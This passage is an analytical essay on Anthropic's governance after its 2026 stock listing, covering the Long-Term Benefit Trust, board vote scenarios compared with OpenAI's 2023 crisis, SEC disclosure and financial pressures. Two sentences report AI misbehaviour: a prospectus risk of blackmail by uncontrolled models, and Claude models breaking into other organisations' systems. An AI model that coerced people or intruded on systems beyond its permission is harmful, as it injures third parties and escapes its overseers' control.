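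The listing forced Anthropic to disclose more, but not immediately. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Reuters had seen a copy by 28 September, The Straits Times reported, and The Information had published some details of the share structure earlier that month. Anthropic declined to comment on that story, and declined again in October, when Reuters wrote about the public version in a story The Standard carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*. Outsiders had 24 days between the prospectus's publication and the first day of trading to study a design that replaced the one they knew.

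### Is the Trust Agreement public?

The Trust Agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. It may have become public with Anthropic's listing, because companies attach important documents to a prospectus as exhibits that anyone can read. Press reports do not mention whether Anthropic attached this one.

SEC rules give some reason to expect disclosure. A company must generally file its charter, its bylaws, and significant contracts with any stockholder named in its prospectus, which includes the Trust. The rule should cover the agreement on information, which Anthropic signed. It also covers the Trust Agreement if Anthropic is a party to it. Companies may black out passages that are immaterial and that they treat as private.

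If Anthropic has filed the agreement, readers can settle several questions that the charter left open. One commenter asked whether the trustees have a positive duty to make sure the company earns a profit, since the lawyers wrote that the trustees must ensure it combines profit with its mission. The same commenter noticed that a separate voting agreement among stockholders might cover the Class T stock, and wondered whether it let somebody else direct the Trust's votes. There is no evidence that it did, and such agreements usually end when a company goes public, but readers could not rule it out from the public documents.

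Other information would remain private even if Anthropic had filed every contract. Neither the company's announcements nor press reports reveal:

- how individual trustees voted on directors or on new trustees
- which candidates Anthropic's leaders objected to when the trustees consulted them
- whether the company has ever refused a request for information
- whether the trustees agreed to the changes made for the listing, and by what vote.

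### How much should the trustees disclose?

In 2024, Stein-Perlman suggested that if Anthropic would not publish the Trust Agreement, it could let an outsider he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement and report any serious concerns. He also asked the company to commit to promptly announcing important changes to the Trust.

A commenter on his criticism made a more general case for disclosure. The commenter argued that few boards are very effective and that outsiders find it hard to tell which ones are, so they should expect any governance structure to be mediocre until they see good evidence otherwise. The commenter added that such evidence may be hard to produce, but that this doesn't justify giving a company the benefit of the doubt. Someone replied that a structure can be ineffective by design or in practice.

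There is a strong case for publishing the Trust's rules so that outsiders can judge its design. Investors and staff are more likely to accept the removal of directors in a crisis if they already know that the trustees have the authority to remove them. Publication has also helped Anthropic before, since Stein-Perlman viewed the voting thresholds more favorably after studying them. Competitors would learn little of use from the rules.

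Judging how the Trust works in practice would require records of what the trustees did, and the case for keeping those private is stronger. A trustee whose dissent became public might find it harder to win re-election from colleagues a few months later. People might refuse to be considered for the board if a rejection could become news, and publishing some safety reports would help attackers.

Another defence of the Trust is that some trustees would not have joined if they had thought it a sham. For people with reputations to lose, such as Ben Bernanke, the decision to join is reasonable evidence, but only of what they believed when they accepted.

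The Federal Reserve, Bernanke's former employer, protects candid discussion without keeping everything secret. On the day of each decision, its interest-rate committee names the members who voted for and against it. The committee publishes minutes three weeks later and full transcripts after about five years. The trustees could similarly publish their votes on directors once a year and their reasons after a longer delay.

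### Would the Trust have to explain a removal?

OpenAI's directors gave the public one paragraph about Altman's dismissal. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic's trustees could have removed a director with less explanation. Neither account from that year mentions a duty to give reasons, and Delaware law ordinarily lets stockholders remove a director without cause.

Since the listing, Anthropic has had to report certain events to the SEC within four business days on a public form called an 8-K. These include the removal of a director and the departure of a chief executive. If a director is removed without cause, the company only has to say that it happened and when. It must describe the circumstances if a director is removed for cause or resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run. A director who resigned in protest and explained why in a letter to the company could therefore expect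 the public to see the letter. The trustees have no equivalent right to have their reasons published, and the company's managers and lawyers would write the 8-K.

A crisis like OpenAI's can also be over before a four-day reporting deadline. If OpenAI had been a listed company, its report on Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November 2023 would have been due on Friday 24 November, since the deadline excludes weekends and Thanksgiving. The two sides had agreed on his return by Tuesday 21 November.

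Securities law could even make explanations shorter, because it punishes misleading statements much more readily than brief ones. A lawyer might therefore advise the trustees to announce a director's removal and add nothing. A listed company's lawyers might have deleted even the vague accusation that OpenAI's directors made. The listing has therefore not fixed this weakness, but Anthropic could do so by requiring the trustees, in the Trust Agreement, to publish a written reason on the day they remove a director.

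The SEC's rules should help more with appointments and changes to the Trust. When a director joins between stockholder meetings, the company must describe on Form 8-K any arrangement under which that person was chosen. This should prevent a repeat of the uncertainty over who appointed Chris Liddell. Anthropic must also report amendments to its charter, so nobody could rewrite the Class T stock's rights without disclosing it. But trustees are neither directors nor officers of the company, and the form does not clearly require a report when one leaves.

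### Will the listing bring more openness?

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press, in a story La Nación carried, that "a lot of people are going to be asking questions" of a listed company. He thinks Anthropic will answer them, partly because securities law requires it to and partly because it wants investors' trust. He thought this incentive could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. Google and Microsoft, which are both listed, already publish regular updates on their efforts to develop AI responsibly.

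The prospectus supports his view, because Anthropic had to describe its new share structure to sell shares to the public. But investors will mostly ask about money. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) anticipated that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burned billions of dollars. Shareholders waiting for that spending to pay off have less reason to ask what the trustees think of a safety test.

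Anthropic also has a reason to reassure investors. The blogger thezvi complained that its prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But the company's list of risks does include possible blackmail by uncontrolled models, according to a newspaper account he quoted.

Gadinis is probably right that the public will learn more about Anthropic as a business, but it will learn more about the Trust only if people ask about it specifically. A shareholder at an annual meeting could ask whether the company had refused any of the trustees' requests that year, but Anthropic would not have to answer.

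## Could the events of November 2023 happen at Anthropic?

Three people who knew Anthropic's structure well gave different answers. On the weekend of Altman's dismissal, Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Dario Amodei claimed less when he spoke to Time in May 2024, saying that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder for something like that to happen". Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI on policy and had spoken with Anthropic while it was structuring the Trust, asked herself the question in TheWrap and answered, "Yes, I think we could."

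They all spoke when the Trust could elect only one of five directors, and they may have meant different things. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive without warning, investors and staff revolted, and the directors backed down. One of these could happen at Anthropic without the others.

Anthropic thinks it is safe from such events because the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. Only the board can do that, and the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI pointed out. But a director elected by the Trust has the same vote as any other, and a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic told Time that it expected the board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". The trustees' influence over Amodei's job therefore depends on whom they put on the board and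 how many votes those people have.

The cases below assume the seat rules as the Associated Press described them. The Trust chooses three directors, the founders' votes choose three, and the Trust nominates a seventh, whom a committee that the founders expect to control must accept. If the committee's consent were not required, the Trust would be much stronger in every case. In the prospectus, thezvi also noticed that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the others.

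### The Trust's directors lose confidence in the chief executive

Suppose the three directors whom the Trust controls conclude that Amodei has been misleading them. Delaware law ordinarily lets a majority of the directors present at a meeting decide, as long as a majority of the whole board attends, which means at least four on a board of seven.

| Situation | Votes to dismiss | Votes against | Result |
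|---|---|---|---|
| The seventh director sides with the Trust's three | 4 | 3 | Amodei is out |
| The seventh director sides with the founders' three | 3 | 4 | Amodei stays |
| The seventh seat is empty and everybody else votes | 3 | 3 | Amodei stays, because a tied motion fails |
| The seventh seat is empty and Amodei leaves the meeting before the vote | 3 | 2 | Amodei is out |

Amodei would have an obvious personal interest in the vote, but no general rule of Delaware law requires a director to leave the room while the board discusses his job. If he stayed and abstained, the motion would still fail, because three votes are not a majority of six people present. With an empty seat, the result could therefore depend on whether he chose to leave.

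Directors who wanted to remove Dario Amodei would find it hard to surprise him. OpenAI's four directors used a bylaw that let them remove colleagues in writing, without a meeting, and Altman found out minutes beforehand. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can act in writing only if all of them sign, so Anthropic's directors would have to hold a meeting and tell Dario and Daniela Amodei about it. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, could gather the outside directors first, since Nasdaq requires regular meetings without executives even at a controlled company. They could reach a view in private, but Dario would be present when they voted. He would get the hearing that WilmerHale said Altman should have had, and some time to rally support.

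If Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei as CEO, he would still be a director. OpenAI's directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board on the same day, but Anthropic's directors cannot remove one another. Stockholders elected Amodei, and the founders control the stockholders' vote. He could keep reading board papers and would have a vote on his successor.

Reversing the decision would take four votes, and the founders' side would already have three. If the seventh director changed sides, as Sutskever did, Amodei could be back within days. The trustees could not replace that director without the committee's consent. OpenAI's board also had no votes to spare, so this part of the story could repeat almost exactly. If the seventh director instead resigned in distress, a motion to reinstate Amodei would fail in a three-to-three vote, and his dismissal would stand.

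The Trust could also help its own three directors hold out. If one of them gave up under pressure, the trustees could elect a replacement who agreed with the dismissal. Toner and McCauley had nobody outside the board who could do this for them, and this power is probably the Trust's most useful addition to OpenAI's arrangement.

A founder who leaves Anthropic can lose their place in Founder LLC, but it is unclear from reports whether being fired counts as leaving. If it does, firing Amodei would leave six founders in Founder LLC, and a three-to-three split among them would let public shareholders decide, under the deadlock rule, who fills his seat on the board.

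### They want to delay a model and the founders disagree

A dispute over a model release is more likely than a dispute over honesty, and both sides could argue that they were serving the mission. The founders could sincerely say that a delay would give the lead to a less careful developer, and the directors appointed by the Trust could reply that this argument would justify releasing anything.

With a full board, the seventh director decides again. If that seat is empty and the vote is tied, the result depends on how the motion is worded. A tie on a motion to delay the release would let it go ahead, while a tie on a motion to approve it would stop it. Accounts of Anthropic's structure include no general rule that the board must approve each new model, so the decision would usually start with management.

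The chief executive may also have had a casting vote. loops, who read the charter in force in early October 2026, found that it let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Amodei could not use that rule in a vote on his own dismissal, where he would plainly have a conflict, but he probably could in a vote on a release, because his shares would not ordinarily count as a conflict. From Jay Kreps's resignation in May until at least early October, the board had six members, three of them chosen by the Trust. If the other three voted together, Amodei's side could not have lost an ordinary vote in those months, which included the discovery that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems.

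Anthropic rewrote its charter for the listing, and press reports do not say whether the casting vote survived. If it did, leaving the seventh seat empty gives the founders control of ordinary business; otherwise, it lets each side block the other.

If the directors won the vote four to three, they would have to say exactly what Anthropic must delay. A model that the public cannot use may still be used by selected customers, or inside the company to write code for the next model. The October charter entitled the trustees to advance notice if Anthropic was going to transfer a sufficiently capable model, for example to another company, but that notice would not cover plans to release or train one.

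Training may matter more than release if models are going to help build their successors. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, considers whether management's own scaling policy, customers, suppliers of computing power, public shareholders or the Trust could still delay Anthropic's next training run once the company is public. It argues that all except the Trust have lost that power or never had it, and that the case for the Trust depends on the terms of the prospectus.

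The directors would also have to make the chief executive obey an order to delay. Their ultimate sanction is to fire him, which also takes four votes, but the four who voted for the delay might not all vote for that. A director who thought the safety tests were incomplete might still consider it reckless to fire Amodei for disagreeing. OpenAI's board had the same problem, as does any board.

If one of the Trust's three directors favoured a quick release, the trustees could replace that director before the vote, whereas at OpenAI nobody outside the board had any say over who would decide a safety question. The trustees would need a defensible reason, though, because a director removed for thinking independently could complain loudly, and the other two would conclude that they could be removed for the same reason.

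### The founders want to weaken the Trust

The founders would apparently need the employees' votes to overrule the Trust. Four of the seven founders might not be enough to start that process, because some of Founder LLC's decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus.

If the founders had to amend the charter, they would ordinarily need the votes of four directors as well. But loops found nothing in the October charter that let stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed the Class T stock to become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent, so loops inferred that the power to dismantle the arrangement must lie in the Trust Agreement. If it still does, the founders and employees could perhaps act without a board vote, and the trustees could not protect themselves by replacing three directors. Libnanews reports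 that the Class T stock has its own conditions of amendment, which is consistent with a separate procedure, but it does not give the numbers.

The founders could do a good deal to weaken the Trust without an override. The nominating committee could refuse one nominee after another for the seventh seat, and each refusal might have a respectable explanation, such as that the candidate sits on too many boards or has invested in a competitor. Meanwhile the Trust would have three votes of six, and if the chief executive still had a casting vote, he could break a tie against it. The founders would not have to persuade four people to abolish anything, and no stockholder would have to vote.

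The trustees could respond, but any response would take longer than leaving a seat empty. They could elect more stubborn people to the three seats they control, refuse to put forward an acceptable but weak candidate, or announce publicly that the committee was obstructing them. They could also go to court if the committee's reasons were a pretence.

Until recently the founders had less power to oppose the Trust. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of the prospectus, shows that the first draft had no founder share. A later draft added it, and the lawyer summed up the result as "the trust picks the board, and the founders carry the vote". The two powers are more lopsided than that suggests, because the founders may be able to change the Trust's powers with the employees' help, but the Trust cannot change the founder share. If Anthropic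 had listed under the first draft, the founders would have held about a tenth of the company and needed outside allies to threaten the trustees.

OpenAI had no legal procedure for abolishing its overseers, though they did face informal pressure, such as the talk of removing Toner. Anthropic's founders could put similar pressure on the trustees, and could also resort to a vote. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders. It gives less detail about what would happen in a dispute between the Trust and the founders, which a Los Angeles Times columnist counted "among the murkier aspects" of the arrangement.

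Accounts of the rules also do not make clear what would happen if the founders were divided. If the deadlock rule also applies to an override, a split among the founders could let hedge funds and index funds decide the Trust's future.

### The trustees see a danger and do nothing

If a safety report showed the trustees that a safeguard had failed repeatedly, but only two of the four were alarmed, the Trust would take no action.

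Suppose three trustees are alarmed and remove one of the Trust's directors for being too trusting, without a successor ready. The Trust's side of the board drops from three votes to two, and even with the seventh director's support it can only tie. Removing a director helps the trustees only if they have a replacement ready, and their past appointments have taken months.

The trustees would then have to consider their chances. Even three new directors would have to persuade the seventh director. If they failed, the trustees would have upset the founders, frightened the market and possibly provoked an override, over a danger they might have misjudged because they are not specialists in AI safety. A sensible trustee could easily decide to send Amodei a strong private letter and do nothing more, and unfortunately could make the same decision every time.

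Having two bodies makes it easier for each to wait for the other to act. The trustees may think that the directors know the details and that the board should make the big decisions, as Anthropic says. The directors may think that the trustees would have replaced somebody if the matter were serious. Management could take the silence of both as approval. OpenAI's directors had no second body to wait for, since those who had doubts could vote on them directly.

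Sutskever waited to move against Altman until resignations from OpenAI's board gave him a majority, and Anthropic's trustees could also wait for a majority. But resignations cannot give the Trust a fourth seat without the nominating committee's consent.

No published rule requires the trustees to take any particular action once they believe there is a danger. Writing a letter might be enough to satisfy their general duty to see that the company strikes a responsible balance. It is unclear from the 2023 accounts whether the trustees may warn a regulator or the public.

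### Would investors and suppliers let a decision stand?

OpenAI's directors had the votes but still lost, because Microsoft and the staff could take the money, computers and people elsewhere. Anthropic's directors have faced different pressures since the listing, some lighter and some heavier.

Anthropic's investors have less leverage than OpenAI's had in November 2023. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, but the buyer gets the same weak vote, and the sale takes no cash out of Anthropic. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it raised more from its IPO, according to The Tech Portal. Amazon, which has no general votes, has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

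Anthropic's share price creates a pressure that OpenAI's board did not face in 2023. OpenAI's investors could only guess what Altman's dismissal had cost them. At Anthropic's listing price, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, a 10% fall would erase $110 billion, and everyone would see the loss within minutes. The trustees own no shares, but the directors they elected owe duties to people who do. The founders would lose billions, as would the charities to which they and their staff have promised stock.

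The founders' bloc of votes could protect a decision or defeat it. If Amodei himself wanted to pause for six months and the Trust's directors agreed, shareholders could do little except sell and sue. OpenAI's directors never had protection like that. If the founders opposed the pause, however, the Trust's directors would face seven people who both manage the company and control the vote. Those founders already know their voting power from the prospectus, while Altman's allies had to circulate a letter in 2023 to find out how much support they had.

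Computing bills put pressure on directors even when there is no crisis. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. That would not quite cover the payments due, even before salaries, so the company has to grow or spend its savings.

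Many of these contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computers, so a pause would save little money. Rijo reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A delay that made Anthropic miss a target might therefore cost far more than the lost sales. Another $42 billion in notes, arranged with Broadcom, helps pay the rent on chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so if all the notes were outstanding for three years, with annual compounding, Anthropic would owe about $54.4 billion.

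Anthropic still looks able to afford a short delay. If holding back a model cut one quarter's revenue by a fifth, the company would lose about $3.4 billion, or less than 3% of its September cash. A director who said it could not survive three more months of testing would be exaggerating. A two-year pause would be much harder to afford if rivals kept releasing models and Anthropic's payments kept coming due. According to prospectus passages quoted in the Los Angeles Times, its five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending whenever they like.

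Suppliers could also turn hostile. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reported that sales through large technology partners made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The same companies supply its computing power and compete with it, and the prospectus warns that the business could suffer if they reduced or repriced that supply. But Anthropic has big contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a subsidiary of SpaceX, so no single company holds the position that Microsoft held at OpenAI. These suppliers also want to be paid. They would probably press the directors in private about when the model was coming out and whether the next payment was safe, and little of that would become public.

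Staff remain the hardest part of this to control. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, against OpenAI's 770 or so in 2023, and its rivals would be happy to hire many of them. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, though most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Being able to sell shares makes it easier for staff to leave, because they no longer need the company to arrange a sale. It may also make a walkout less urgent, because there is no single deal that a dismissal could ruin. Nothing in the Trust's design would stop employees from leaving with a popular founder, and the trustees' only real defence is to have explained themselves well beforehand.

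### A check that never acts

OpenAI's board acted and lost. On a harsher reading, Anthropic's Trust may avoid the same defeat because it is too weak or too cautious to act.

Israel was reassuring investors when he said that a sudden dismissal could not happen, and the vote counts give his claim some support. Four people were enough to dismiss Altman. Dismissing Amodei against the founders' wishes would take the votes of the Trust's three directors and the seventh director. If any of the Trust's three hesitated, it would also take three trustees to replace that director. Seven people might therefore have to agree, one of whom the founders would probably have approved in advance. People who want a strong check on the chief executive have reason to find this worrying.

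Supporters of the Trust's design can say that it lets trustees who are uneasy about a chief executive change the board gradually, through ordinary appointments that would not provoke protests, and that it was never meant for a coup. By the time a crisis came, the directors might already be people who would ask the right questions. Amodei would know this, and a chief executive who expects three sceptical votes may bring a safer plan to the meeting. Moving slowly also reduces the risk of a mistaken dismissal, which would do great damage at a company worth a trillion dollars. A trustee who holds back this year can still act next year, whereas Toner and McCauley lost their seats when they lost the argument and had no influence over what OpenAI did next.

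That is a good argument for a Trust that fills its seats promptly and chooses people who might disagree with the founders. So far the appointments have been late and conventional. Opponents can add that OpenAI's failure at least happened in public. Within a week the public learned that the board could not control the company, and the attorneys general could later point to that history when they set conditions. If Anthropic's trustees quietly gave way, customers, employees and legislators might go on believing that somebody independent could restrain the company.

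The criticism that the Trust is weak is convincing when the Trust and the founders disagree. It is much less convincing when outside investors want something that both oppose, because the founder share and the Trust's seats together make Anthropic's board harder to pressure than OpenAI's was. This protection is valuable because most of the pressure described in this section comes from outside, but it depends on the founders continuing to want roughly what the trustees want.

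Amodei's answer that this would be "much harder" at Anthropic is the fairest of the three given in 2023 and 2024, though the design also makes a justified dismissal harder. Hadfield was also right that it could happen. The most likely route would be a seventh director voting against Amodei and regretting it within days.

The choice of the seventh director is therefore a better test of the Trust than any press release from its trustees. Outsiders should be able to see how long the seat took to fill and whether the new director has ever publicly disagreed with the founders about anything that cost money.
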